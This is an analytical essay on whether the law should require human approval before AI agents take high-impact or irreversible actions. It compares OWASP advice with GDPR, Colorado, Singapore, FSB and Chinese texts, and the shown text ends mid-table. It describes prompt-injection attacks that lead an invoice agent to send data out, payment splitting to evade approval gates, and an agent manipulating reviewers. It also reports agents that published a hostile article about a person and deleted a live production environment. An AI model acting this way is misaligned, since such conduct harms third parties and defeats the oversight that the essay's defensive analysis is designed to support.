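# Human approval for high-impact AI agent actions as a legal requirement

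## Why security guidance asks for human approval, and what changes when a law does

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out several steps towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which produces text in reply to text. The agent acts by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that do things like send mail, search a database or start a bank transfer. The model can make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate it. Security specialists therefore advise the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an agent to use, to have a person approve the most consequential steps before they happen. If a legislature makes that advice binding, judges, regulators and company lawyers have to apply wording that security engineers wrote for one another.

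### One action, from request to execution

In an invented example, an accounts agent at a wholesale company reads invoices, pays suppliers, writes to customers, edits records and deletes old files. It takes 2,000 actions a day, where an action is one call to a tool that reads or changes something outside the model.

A paper supplier's invoice for €4,200 arrives by email. The software around the model passes the model the text of the invoice and a description of the available tools. The model cannot move money itself, so it writes a short piece of structured text that names the payment tool and fills in the payee, the account number and the amount. The software reads this text and calls the payment tool, which identifies itself to the bank with a credential, such as a digital token, that the company issued for the purpose. The agent's permission is whatever the bank lets the holder of that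 credential do, which might be payments up to €5,000 or everything the finance director could do. The bank moves the money, the tool returns a confirmation, and the model's next call marks the invoice as paid.

An agent's action space is everything it could technically do with its tools and permissions, which can be far more than it does on a normal day. With the finance director's credential, the accounts agent could empty the company's account, although its work has never required that.

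An approval gate holds an action until a person allows it, and an action that the rules send there is a gated action. In the example, the gate sits between the model's structured text and the bank. The software holds the call, shows it to someone in the accounts team and waits. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents this kind of arrangement as "return of control". The agent hands the call to the deployer's own application, which can show it to a user, run its own checks, change the details or reject it. Builders turn this on for a whole group of actions at once, so if "look up invoice" and "pay invoice" are in the same group, both go to the application. *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a paper that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released for peer review, describes a more elaborate design in which separate components intercept the action, apply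 the policy, handle approval or deferral, and write a receipt.

### Excessive agency and its three causes

The reasoning behind such gates is easiest to follow in the work of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. This non-profit foundation publishes ranked lists of security risks to help developers and security staff set priorities. Its 2025 list for LLM applications ranks "Excessive Agency" sixth. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the term as the weakness that lets damaging actions happen when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the model to malfunction.

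Sometimes the model makes a mistake, such as reading €420.00 as €42,000. In other cases an attacker causes the malfunction by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an invoice might contain white text on a white background that tells the agent to email the customer list to an outside address. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* describes a similar case, in which an attacker tricks an invoice-processing agent into sending sensitive documents out through its email tool. Filters offer only partial protection. In an article by the software security firm ReversingLabs, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explains that a model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel and nothing reliably separates the two, so each defence lowers the probability of an attack without bringing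 it to zero.

OWASP traces the resulting damage to three causes:

- Excessive functionality: the agent has tools, or functions within tools, that its job does not require. A developer wants an agent to read documents and installs an extension that can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the credential behind a tool opens more than the task needs. A tool for reading data logs in to the database under an identity that may also insert, update and delete.
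- Excessive autonomy: a high-impact action goes ahead without an independent check. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents and never asks the user to confirm.

OWASP lists eight preventive measures against these. The first five limit what the agent can reach: fewer tools, fewer functions, no open-ended tools such as a general command line, smaller permissions, and execution under the particular user's identity. The sixth is to require a person "to approve high-impact actions before they are taken". For example, OWASP advises that an app that writes and posts social media content for a user should have an approval routine inside the function that does the posting.

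The seventh measure is complete mediation, the security principle that a protected system checks every request, with no path around the check. A gate depends on it. Suppose the wholesale company builds its gate into the payment tool but also gives the agent a general command-line tool. An injected instruction could then lead the agent to contact the bank by that other route, and the person at the gate would see nothing. OWASP therefore advises builders to put the decision about whether an action may happen in the downstream system, here the bank or the company's payment server, and to leave the model out of that decision. (The eighth measure is secure coding, with particular care over inputs. Logging and limits on the rate of actions appear separately, as ways to reduce damage that has already begun.)

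OWASP's attack scenario shows how approval relates to the other measures. An assistant that summarises a person's email uses an extension that can also send mail, and a malicious message tricks the model into forwarding private information to the attacker. OWASP offers three remedies, which can be used alone or together: an extension that can only read, a login that only permits reading, and a rule that the user reviews every draft and presses "send". The read-only extension and login work even when nobody is paying attention. The review leaves the agent able to send mail and relies on a person to notice something wrong. Approval is therefore arguably the weakest of the three, but it is the only one that suits an agent whose job includes the dangerous action, such as paying suppliers. Approval addresses the risk that remains after the deployer has removed every capability the agent doesn't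 need.

### A word without a definition

OWASP's 2025 text does not define "high-impact" or set a threshold for it. Its two examples, deleting documents and posting on social media, have little in common, since one destroys something that belongs to the user and the other publishes something in the user's name. Without a threshold, the text does not distinguish deleting a duplicate file from deleting the only copy of a contract.

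Others have filled the gap with their own lists. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's version of the advice for phone app developers, calls for explicit approval of actions that include deleting data, making in-app purchases, sending messages and changing critical settings. Google compares this approval to a manager's signature on a major decision, and it uses "critical", "important or risky" and "high-impact" interchangeably. The checklist in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security testing firm Citadelo, includes sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions. Both lists include deleting, paying and sending, but neither specifies an amount of money or a number of recipients.

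For the accounts agent, the choice of list decides how much work people have to do. Suppose a broad list takes in every payment, every letter to a customer, every deletion, and any edit to a bank detail or an amount owed. A narrow list takes in only payments above €10,000, letters that threaten legal action, deletions of files without a backup, and edits to a supplier's bank details. The company's invented day then looks like this:

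| Type of action | Per day | On the broad list | On the narrow list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and records | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing records | 420 | 20 | 5 |
| Writing to customers | 250 | 250 | 15 |
| Paying suppliers | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Deleting old files | 30 | 30 | 8 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 40 |

A person reviews a fifth of all actions under the broad list and a fiftieth under the narrow one. Letters to customers make up 250 of the 400 actions reviewed under the broad list, so most of that workload depends on whether sending a message counts as high-impact. The company's accountant would perhaps have chosen to review the €4,200 payment to the paper supplier but not the routine letters, and neither list does that.

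### The 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) published its next edition in early August 2026, and Excessive Agency moved from sixth place to third. OWASP also changed how it ranks risks. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, which sells security testing tools, earlier rankings were based on practitioners' votes, which now count for three-quarters of the weight. The other quarter comes from data on 7,714 real incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. In OWASP's 2 September announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity called Excessive Agency the risk on which the experts and the incident data agree most clearly.

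That is good evidence that giving agents too much power to act causes real damage. It is much weaker evidence for approval gates, because the category covers all three causes and the ranking does not separate incidents that human approval would have stopped from those that narrower permissions would have prevented.

The advice on approval seems to have changed little. Citadelo, which compared the two editions, reports that the mitigations "did not change much from 2025" and that OWASP still recommends human approval for high-impact actions. A Zenity post by a co-lead of the list describes the edition as a new ranking of the same risks. None of the three firms mentions a new definition of "high-impact", and Citadelo's checklist is its own, not OWASP's.

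The argument behind the advice did change. The project leaders now tell builders to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, made the case for this to ReversingLabs, arguing that nobody can guarantee what a model will do with untrusted input, but software can consistently enforce permissions that limit what a fooled model may do. An approval gate only partly fits this approach, because the software holds the call predictably but leaves the decision to a person, who is not predictable.

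Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objected in the same article that security teams will hear "contain the damage" and add one more approval step. He argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent produces it afresh each time it runs. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system correct itself. The objection has force against a standing permission, which approves a whole class of future actions at once, such as "always allow payments to this supplier", but less against a gate on a single action. When the payment call reaches the accounts team, the payee, account and amount are already fixed, and a person can compare them with the invoice. Quick detection is also of little use for a payment that the bank will not return.

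The 2026 edition also distinguishes a model that serves as a component of an application from a model that acts, with its own tools and memory. OWASP covers the second kind in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. According to Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, that list includes a warning that people tend to approve an agent's recommendations blindly. OWASP has also taken over a technical standard for enforcement, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, under which agent platforms provide fixed points where outside rules can intervene while the agent runs. If platforms adopt it, a deployer could attach the same gate to agents from different makers, which would matter to a regulator who wanted to require one.

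### Approval as a duty and approval as a test

A law can use approval in two different ways. One is to require whoever deploys an agent to make sure a person has approved each high-impact action before it goes ahead. This rule applies to each action separately, so if the accounts agent makes one payment of €12,000 without approval, the company breaks the rule, even if it handled the rest of the day's business carefully.

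A law can instead use approval to classify whole systems. Systems that need a person's approval to act count as tools and fall under the ordinary rules for software, while systems that can act without it count as autonomous and face restrictions, such as a licence requirement or a ban from certain kinds of work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar test. Its limits on automated decisions apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a decision with real human involvement falls outside them.

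The difference shows in what a company will argue. Under a duty, every gate is a cost, and the wholesale company will say that its letters to customers are not high-impact. Under a classification test, a gate earns the company lighter treatment for everything else the agent does, and the company will say that the gates it has are enough. On the narrow list, 1,960 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions happen without anyone's approval. Whether such a system "needs approval" depends on whether the law means approval for every action, for every high-impact action or for at least one, and a drafter who leaves this open invites the last reading. (Whether gates limit an agent's autonomy at all is a further dispute.)

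Mistakes also have different consequences under the two uses. Under the duty, a forgotten approval gate is one violation or a series of them. Under the test, it could immediately move the entire system into the restricted class. That result would be out of proportion to the omission, and a court that found it harsh would be tempted to read the test loosely.

### From advice to law

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out that neither of OWASP's lists is a compliance framework, although companies can map both onto obligations such as those in the European Union's AI Act. A builder who requires human approval for thirty kinds of action but overlooks another has followed the advice imperfectly without breaking a rule.

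A sound reason to require approval by law, rather than only advise it, is that an agent can harm people who have no say in its actions. In both of OWASP's examples, the user who approves the action is also the person who stands to lose, because the user owns the documents and the post appears under the user's name. The accounts agent, however, can leave a supplier unpaid or send a customer a demand for a debt that she settled last month. A company that requires approval for its own protection will start with large payments and leave letters until last, if it covers them at all. A legal duty can make it take account of the supplier and the customer as well.

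A law needs definitions that hold up when challenged. An engineer can use judgement to decide what "high-impact" means and revise the definition next week. In court, the company's lawyers will ask who must be affected, since €9,000 is a small sum for a wholesaler but may be a month's income for a sole trader. They will also ask whether the rule depends on what the company knew at the time or on how things turned out, for instance when a routine deletion removed the one file that a tax inspector later wanted. Where the penalty is serious, courts in many countries resolve real doubt about the wording in favour of the accused, so a vague definition tends to be applied narrowly.

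When a law requires approval, deployers must also be able to prove they complied, which OWASP's advice on approval does not require. They can record who approved what and when, for example with the receipts in the Cloud Security Alliance's design. Such a record would not prove that the employee who pressed "approve" looked at details such as the account number. Auth0 describes how an agent can use a convincing rationale to get a person to perform the final step, after which the records show a properly approved action and no sign of the manipulation.

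Finally, a legal duty changes a company's motive. A company that follows security advice wants to avoid a loss, so a gate that nobody takes seriously is no use to it. A company under a legal duty also wants to satisfy the wording, preferably at low cost. It can split a €15,000 payment into two of €7,500 to stay below the narrow list's threshold, offer a button that approves fifty items together, or give the task to the most junior person in the office. A company acting in good faith might do most of this simply because it is busy. The cheapest response may be to skip the first five of OWASP's measures. If the statute mentions only approval, the wholesale company can let the agent keep the finance director's credential and put a confirmation box in front of it.

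## What counts as a high-impact action

OWASP recommends approval for high-impact actions but does not define them, so a legislature that adopts the advice has to supply a test. Existing texts use at least five tests, based on the effect on a person, the kind of action, the amount of money, the deployer's own view of the risk, or who has the authority to decide. Two of the texts are legislation, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a Colorado statute, and neither requires approval before an action. Advance approval appears only in guidance and policy documents, which carry no penalties of their own.

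### Effect on a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by ending a contract. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions the Article covers. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented.

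Suppose that four of the accounts agent's 420 daily record edits each close the trade-credit account of a sole trader, who can then no longer buy now and pay in thirty days. Article 22 very probably covers those four decisions. It may also cover a few of the fifteen letters that threaten legal action, since a frightened customer might pay a debt she does not owe. If the agent misreads an invoice for €420.00 and pays a supplier €42,000, the Article does not apply, because it protects individuals and only the wholesale company loses money. As an approval rule, this test would send a handful of the day's 2,000 actions to a person and let every mistaken payment to a company through. It would send few actions for approval unnecessarily, although it might still include an account closure that the customer herself had requested.

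Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also focuses on the person affected, but it specifies which areas of life matter. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), and it replaced the Colorado AI Act of 2024 before that act took effect. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

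In the statute, a "consequential decision" can be an action or a determination as well as a decision in the ordinary sense. It must be about a particular consumer, and it must concern either the supply of something in one of seven domains or her own access, eligibility, selection or pay there. The domains are education, employment, residential property, financial or lending services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Decisions on price or terms count if they are likely to materially limit access. The definition excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions, actions, and business processes" that do not materially influence access or pricing, such as routine scheduling, customer service triage and "communication of decisions".

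The word "action" makes this definition a better fit for agents than Article 22, which covers only decisions, but the seven domains cause difficulty. Closing a customer's credit account probably relates to a financial or lending service. Holding back €9,000 that the company owes a self-employed carpenter does not fall under employment, because that domain covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Paying the carpenter's invoice late would therefore not be consequential, even if it cost the carpenter as much income as late wages, which would be. The definition also excludes activities relating to technologies for fraud prevention, so if the agent froze an account because it suspected fraud, the company could argue that the statute did not apply, however much the freeze harmed the customer.

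Colorado uses the definition to decide which consumers can request human review and reconsideration after an adverse outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable". A rule on prior approval could also apply only to adverse outcomes, since the agent's proposed action already shows whether it is about to refuse or grant credit, for example. That would roughly halve the number of actions needing approval in areas where grants and refusals are equally common.

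### Kinds of action

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that want to deploy agents. It tells them to define checkpoints that require human approval, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions", but leaves "high-stakes" as open as OWASP left "high-impact". (Whether an action can be undone is a separate test with its own difficulties.) The framework gives concrete examples in its description of four levels of human involvement, which IMDA adapted from work at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

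At the level where agent and human "collaborate", the agent needs approval at significant steps, "such as before writing to a database or making a payment". At the level where the agent "operates" and the human only approves, it has to ask only after a failure or before a critical step, "such as deleting a database or making a payment above a predefined amount". Of the remaining two levels, one requires human approval for everything and the other for nothing.

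These examples give very different results for the accounts agent. The collaborative level requires approval for all 420 record edits and all 100 payments, or 520 actions a day, and 550 if deleting a stored file counts as writing to a database. A hundred of those edits only mark an invoice as paid, so the reviewer would approve each payment and then approve the record of it. The looser level, with a limit of €10,000, requires approval for twelve payments. It covers none of the agent's deletions, because the agent deletes files but never a whole database. Neither example covers letters to customers. IMDA offers these as illustrations, and a drafter who copied one into a statute would be choosing between 520 approvals a day and twelve without having considered which actions cause harm.

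### Amounts of money

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. Its consultation draft of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists controls for agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. These include "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". Dual authorisation means that two people must agree. The draft does not specify the value, and it describes its twelve practices as a menu, not an international standard or a prescriptive approach. The FSB's decisions are not binding under its charter.

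Software can apply a monetary threshold without judgement, and everyone can predict the result. But the number of payments that need approval depends heavily on the amount chosen. If 80 of the accounts agent's 100 daily payments exceed €1,000, 30 exceed €5,000 and 12 exceed €10,000, a bank or regulator that lowers the threshold from €10,000 to €1,000 increases the approval workload almost sevenfold. The threshold also doesn't cover actions with no monetary amount, such as deleting a file or writing to a customer.

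The FSB's draft also used criteria other than value. It suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need approval, the latter being "high risk actions or steps outside of the agent's initial human-defined scope". The scope test is useful because it adds almost no work on a normal day, when the accounts agent can pay, write, edit and delete as its job requires without review. If a hidden instruction in an invoice leads the agent to export the customer list, that step is outside its scope and stops until someone approves it. The test cannot catch a mistake within the job, such as the €42,000 payment, and it works only if someone has defined the job narrowly enough.

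### The deployer's own triggers

The FSB published its final text on 15 October 2026 and moved further towards letting each firm decide which actions need human approval. Firms should set "clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval", according to the Reuters report *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, carried by CNA. The Greek technology site Infocom describes these triggers as specific conditions that each institution defines according to the risks of the application. The FSB added that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. It also withdrew a suggestion that institutions treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like humans. It had cited feedback on the draft and growing interest in agents as reasons for strengthening this part of the text.

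A case study in IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, set such triggers when it replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to a sample audit every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to live systems and security settings.

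A court would have trouble with two parts of this scheme. First, Dayos puts "access requests" in the automatic tier and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, yet granting a colleague access to a folder is a change of permissions. Whoever labels the request therefore decides whether it is automatic or forbidden. Second, the third question, whether review is realistic, is partly about convenience. A firm can sensibly ask it, but if a statute made it part of the definition, an action could stop being high-impact because the firm had too few reviewers.

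Under an open standard of this kind, the wholesale company might decide that it can absorb losses of up to €25,000 and require approval only for payments above that amount. That trigger is clear and based on risk, but it would not require approval before the agent sends a customer a demand for a debt she has already paid.

### Who holds the decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued *Implementation Opinions* on AI agents. According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, item 6 calls for clear boundaries between "decisions reserved exclusively for users, decisions requiring user authorization, and autonomous agent decisions". Users should keep the right to know and the final say even over an agent's autonomous decisions, and agents must stay within the scope of the user's authorisation.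 The document is a policy that directs further work by regulators and industry, and item 6 attaches no penalty. Item 11 also distinguishes uses by sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and recalls, while office and entertainment uses rely mainly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation.

Item 6 concerns who is entitled to make a decision, regardless of how serious the decision is. This addresses a real worry, as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists unauthorised actions among the risks that come with agents' high autonomy and wide permissions. Its examples of agents begin with mobile phone assistants, where the user is plainly the phone's owner. In a wholesale company, the "user" could be the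 clerk who starts the agent each morning, the finance director whose credential the agent holds, or the company itself.

Suppose the company chooses the finance director. She might reserve changes to suppliers' bank details for staff, require authorisation for payments, and leave everything else to the agent. She could then authorise "all payments to existing suppliers up to €10,000" once, in January, and item 6 would not require the agent to ask again. Geopolitechs lists questions the document raises for product makers, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files or email customers. Item 6 does not assign any of these actions to a category.

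The category of decisions reserved for users is still worth borrowing. Dayos's forbidden tier and the FSB draft's prohibited actions serve the same purpose. If a statute recognises only actions the agent may take freely and actions that need approval, even the most dangerous actions need only approval, which a tired reviewer can give with one click. A few actions, such as raising the agent's own payment limit, are safer if the agent can't request them at all.

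### Four hard cases

The differences between the tests are clearest in cases that fit none of them neatly. In the table, the company in the first case owes the payee nothing, and any test that uses an amount has a limit of €10,000.

| Test | €450,000 sent as fifty payments of €9,000 | 10,000 mild emails | Reporting a late payer to a credit agency | Deleting a database, in a test system and a live one |
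|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a person (GDPR, Colorado) | Misses it, since the company bears the loss | Probably misses it, as no recipient suffers much | GDPR probably covers it, Colorado arguably | Misses both, since a deletion is rarely a decision about someone |
| Database writes and payments (IMDA's stricter example) | Gates all fifty, one by one | Misses it | Gates it if the agency's database counts | Gates both |
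| Value threshold (FSB draft) | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses both |
| Deployer's own triggers (FSB final text) | The company has a motive to catch it | The company has some motive | The company has little motive | The company has a motive to gate the live system |
| Who holds the decision (China) | Misses it if a standing permission covers small payments | Misses it if the user authorised mailings | The customer is not the user and has no say | Depends on how the user worded the authorisation |

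Splitting a large payment into smaller ones can evade a threshold that applies to each payment separately. To prevent this, a payment server can keep a running total for each payee over thirty days and stop any payment that would take the total past the limit. With a limit of €10,000, a first payment of €9,000 goes through, but a second payment of €9,000 is stopped because it would bring the total to €18,000. European payment rules already use similar counters for small payments.

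Running totals have drawbacks. If the paper supplier sends ten invoices of €4,200 a month, the third takes the total to €12,600, and a person then has to review eight ordinary invoices out of ten. An attacker can also split the money between accounts. With *k* accounts and a limit of *T* for each, up to *k* × *T* can leave without approval in one period, which for fifty accounts comes to €500,000. A second total across all payees would reduce the possible loss but not eliminate it. If the agent's 88 payments below €10,000 add up to about €240,000 on an ordinary day, the company would have to set a daily ceiling somewhat higher, perhaps at €300,000, and a thief could still take €60,000 without approval. A total that counts only payments to accounts the company first paid within the last ninety days would probably work better, because it excludes regular suppliers, and diverted money has to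 go to an account the thief controls, which is likely to be new.

A legislature could also forbid splitting a payment "in order to avoid approval", as it would for an employee. With an agent, it is unclear whose purpose a court should examine. The model may have split the payment because smaller ones went through faster in the past, even though nobody at the company wanted or knew about the split. A threshold applied to the running total of payments does not require a court to determine purpose.

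**Accumulation.** Actions that are harmless one at a time can do serious harm together. Each of the 10,000 emails tells one customer that deliveries may run a little late next month, which leaves that customer no worse off. But if several hundred customers move their orders elsewhere, and a supplier hears of it and demands cash in advance, the company is in serious trouble. At its usual rate of 250 letters a day, the agent would need forty days to send them all, but in a faulty loop it might need only an hour. If all the emails went to one small public office, they could block its inbox. IMDA warns of this kind of harm, mentioning agents that overwhelm external systems with requests.

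For mass mailings, it makes more sense to count recipients than to require approval for every message, which would put the same harmless text before a reviewer 10,000 times. The mailing would stop for approval when, say, a fifty-first person is about to receive much the same text in one day. The reviewer then sees the text and the list of addresses together, which is the only way to see the danger. Monthly account statements would stop too, but each mailing would need only one approval. A weakness of this rule is that a language model can word every email differently, so the system has to count messages sent and treat similar wording as a secondary signal.

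Counting does not help when one small error spreads through different kinds of action. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which causes later steps to order too much or too little. In the accounts agent's case, a wrong edit to a customer's balance could lead to a demand letter and then to the closure of her account. A person who approves the closure will find that it agrees with the wrong balance on the screen. The broad list, which requires approval for any edit to an amount owed, would catch the error at its source, but it would require about twenty approvals a day, most of them for correct edits.

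When several agents work together, an error can pass from one to the next. In *Response to Consultation*, Ramasamy asked the FSB to address the "compositional risk" that arises where one agent hands its work to another, because the draft mentioned unforeseen interactions only briefly.

**Harm to outsiders.** When a customer pays late, the accounts agent might report it to a credit reference agency. The report is a one-line upload and involves no payment, but if it is wrong, the customer may lose a mortgage. Of the five tests, only the effect on a person reliably covers this harm, and even then a company could argue that it merely passed on a fact and that the bank made the decision. The problem is sharper when an agent publishes an attack on someone. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) mentions an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal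 assistants, which wrote and published a hostile article in February 2026 about a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution. The article is hardly a "decision" about the volunteer under Article 22, and publishing is not among Colorado's seven domains. A list that included "publish under the user's name", which is close to OWASP's social media example, would have covered it.

**Test and live systems.** Gardhouse and Oueslati also report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and so caused a 13-hour regional outage at AWS. Developers use the same command to delete test environments all the time. If a rule lists only the command, it requires approval in both cases, and people learn to click through the requests because nearly every deletion they see is harmless. The rule therefore has to refer to the target as well as the command,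 and it should not rely on the agent's own belief about which environment it is in, which may be wrong. Instead, the server that holds the data can be labeled "live" and require approval whatever the agent assumes. These labels need to be assigned carefully, because a test copy may contain real customers' records, and a test mail server connected to the internet sends real mail.

### Fixed lists and open standards

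The five tests reflect an old choice in lawmaking between a fixed list and an open standard. With a list, a deployer knows in advance what to build, a regulator can check it quickly, and a court need not guess. That certainty requires detailed drafting. Colorado's statute exempts calculators, spell-checkers and web hosting by name, and it exempts spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and use no machine learning or language models. Office software could fail that condition after an ordinary update.

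Lists also go out of date. The EU's AI Act names types of attack that providers of high-risk systems must guard against, such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that these threats were familiar before agents spread, and that the list omits prompt injection, the threat most relevant to agents. The FSB's final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), gives another reason: "The actions and capabilities of agents can also change over time", especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A list that covered the accounts agent's high-impact actions in March could therefore miss new ones by June.

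Agents that operate a computer directly make the problem worse. IMDA describes them as agents that mainly use a computer and a browser, scrolling, clicking and typing as a person would, without task-specific tools. Software monitoring such an agent records only a click at a certain point on the screen, without the label "pay invoice" or an amount. A list of tool names is useless for these agents, and a value threshold works only if the bank applies it.

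An open standard such as "high risk" avoids these problems because it covers next year's tools as well as this year's. Its weakness is that the firm is the first to apply it. Better Markets, an American advocacy group for financial reform, told the FSB that when firms have a commercial reason to move fast, a voluntary menu may become a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". It was criticizing the June draft, but the point applies at least as strongly to triggers that each firm writes for itself. A binding open standard would be stronger than a menu because a regulator could reject the wholesale company's €25,000 trigger. But the regulator would first have to learn of the trigger, probably after a customer complained.

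Most working systems combine open standards with more specific guidance. Colorado's attorney general may adopt rules on what it means for a system to "materially influence" a decision, including presumptions, examples and objective indicators, so the statute can keep its open phrase while the examples change. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company sixty days to fix a violation before taking action, in most cases where it can still be fixed. This reasonably addresses the complaint that open standards punish honest misreadings, but it does little for someone whose mortgage application has already been rejected.

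The law should probably combine a short list of actions that require approval, which deployers may extend but not shorten, with a general duty to add triggers for high-impact actions the list omits. Each entry should describe an effect and a target, such as "deletes live records for which no backup exists", rather than name a command. The list should also set limits on running totals, so that deployers can't avoid approval by splitting a large action into smaller ones.

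Judging by the table, a legislature should begin its list with actions that hurt outsiders, such as a report to a credit agency or a late payment to the carpenter. An open standard will usually be enough for the wholesale company's own bank account and live database. This division fails where a company handles other people's money, which may be why the FSB's draft singled out customers' funds. It also fails where a company is so close to insolvency that its losses would fall on its creditors and staff. For both kinds of company, a fixed limit on payments still makes sense, with running totals that the bank enforces.

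## What counts as an irreversible action

Irreversibility, the other trigger for approval in IMDA's framework, depends on facts outside the action. If the accounts agent deletes a customer's file, the company can quickly restore it from a nightly backup but may never recover it without one, even though the agent's command is the same in both cases. A statute that uses the word "irreversible" therefore has to state which facts count.

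### Four parameters

An action is reversible for a given party, time limit and budget if that party can restore the relevant state within those limits. Otherwise it is irreversible for that party within those limits, though another party, or the same party with more time or money, might still undo it.

A definition of irreversible action must specify what has to return to the condition it would have been in without the action. Suppose an agent overwrites one customer's balance at 9 a.m., and at noon a clerk restores the previous night's copy of the whole database. This recovers the balance but erases three hours of correct edits. The rule should therefore refer to the record that the agent changed, and treat any other losses as damage caused by the repair.

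Whether an action is reversible can depend on who is trying to reverse it, and this matters most when the action affects someone outside the company that deployed the agent. If an agent sends a credit agency a wrong report about a customer, the company can withdraw it with one more upload, while the customer can only ask for a correction and wait. A statute that treated the report as reversible because the customer might get it corrected by complaining would make her responsible for repairing the company's mistake. The definition should therefore depend on what the company can restore.

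Time needs the most careful drafting, because nobody can start a repair before noticing the mistake. Let *d* be the time until someone notices, *r* the time the repair takes, and *w* the window during which a repair remains possible. The company can undo the mistake in time only if *d* is shorter than *w* and *d* + *r* is no longer than T. If the company keeps backups for thirty days, *w* is thirty days, and copying a file back may take an hour. But if staff check the old files only once every ninety days, and wrong deletions happen evenly over the year, they will notice only about a third of the deletions before the backups expire, and the rest will be permanent.

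Cost covers money, staff time and any damage the repair causes. Raising T or C can make irreversible actions count as reversible, but never the opposite. The wholesale company could undo most of what its agent does in a day if it had a year and a million euros, but very little if it had one minute and no budget. If a statute doesn't set figures for T and C, each company will pick its own, and a company that wants fewer approval gates will pick high ones.

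The word "can" is also hard to apply, because nobody knows when the agent proposes an action whether a later repair would succeed. The rule therefore has to go by how such repairs usually turn out. An action should not count as reversible if undoing it requires the consent of someone who profits by refusing, such as a thief who holds the money.

### Technical, practical and legal reversal

A company can call an action reversible in a technical, practical or legal sense. An action is technically reversible if the system has an operation that restores the earlier state, such as loading a backup. It is practically reversible if people can carry out the reversal within the time limit T and the cost limit C. It is legally reversible if someone has an enforceable right to the earlier position, or to the nearest thing a court can order, such as a refund.

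An action is often reversible in one sense but not in another. Some office mail programs have a recall command, but it generally fails once the recipient has opened the message or if they use a different mail system. A company that has paid a thief has a legal right to the money but is unlikely to get it back. A court can declare a contract void and treat the parties as if they had never been bound, which software cannot do, but the court cannot return food that the buyer has eaten.

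Disclosing information is irreversible. If an agent sends the customer list to a competitor, a court can order the competitor to delete the list and not use it, but the competitor's sales manager will still remember the largest customers.

Undoing a series of actions is harder than undoing one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a design borrowed from databases in which every step of a task is "compensatable", meaning that another step can cancel its effect. Without these cancelling steps, stopping an agent halfway can leave things worse than letting it finish. For example, the accounts agent might have closed a customer's old account but not yet opened the new one. Gardhouse and Oueslati similarly criticize the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act for treating halting a system as straightforward, when an agent that places orders and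 executes transactions may have no clearly defined "safe state" to return to.

### Six actions against the definition

Suppose a statute sets T at seven days and C at €500, and takes the deployer as P.

| Action | State to restore | Reversible? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a mail | The recipient has not seen it | No, once it arrives | A server that holds outgoing mail for ten minutes |
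| Deleting a file with a 30-day backup | The file exists | Yes, if someone notices within the week | An agent that can delete the backup too |
| Publishing a post | No outsider has the text | No, since readers may have copied it | A waiting period before publication |
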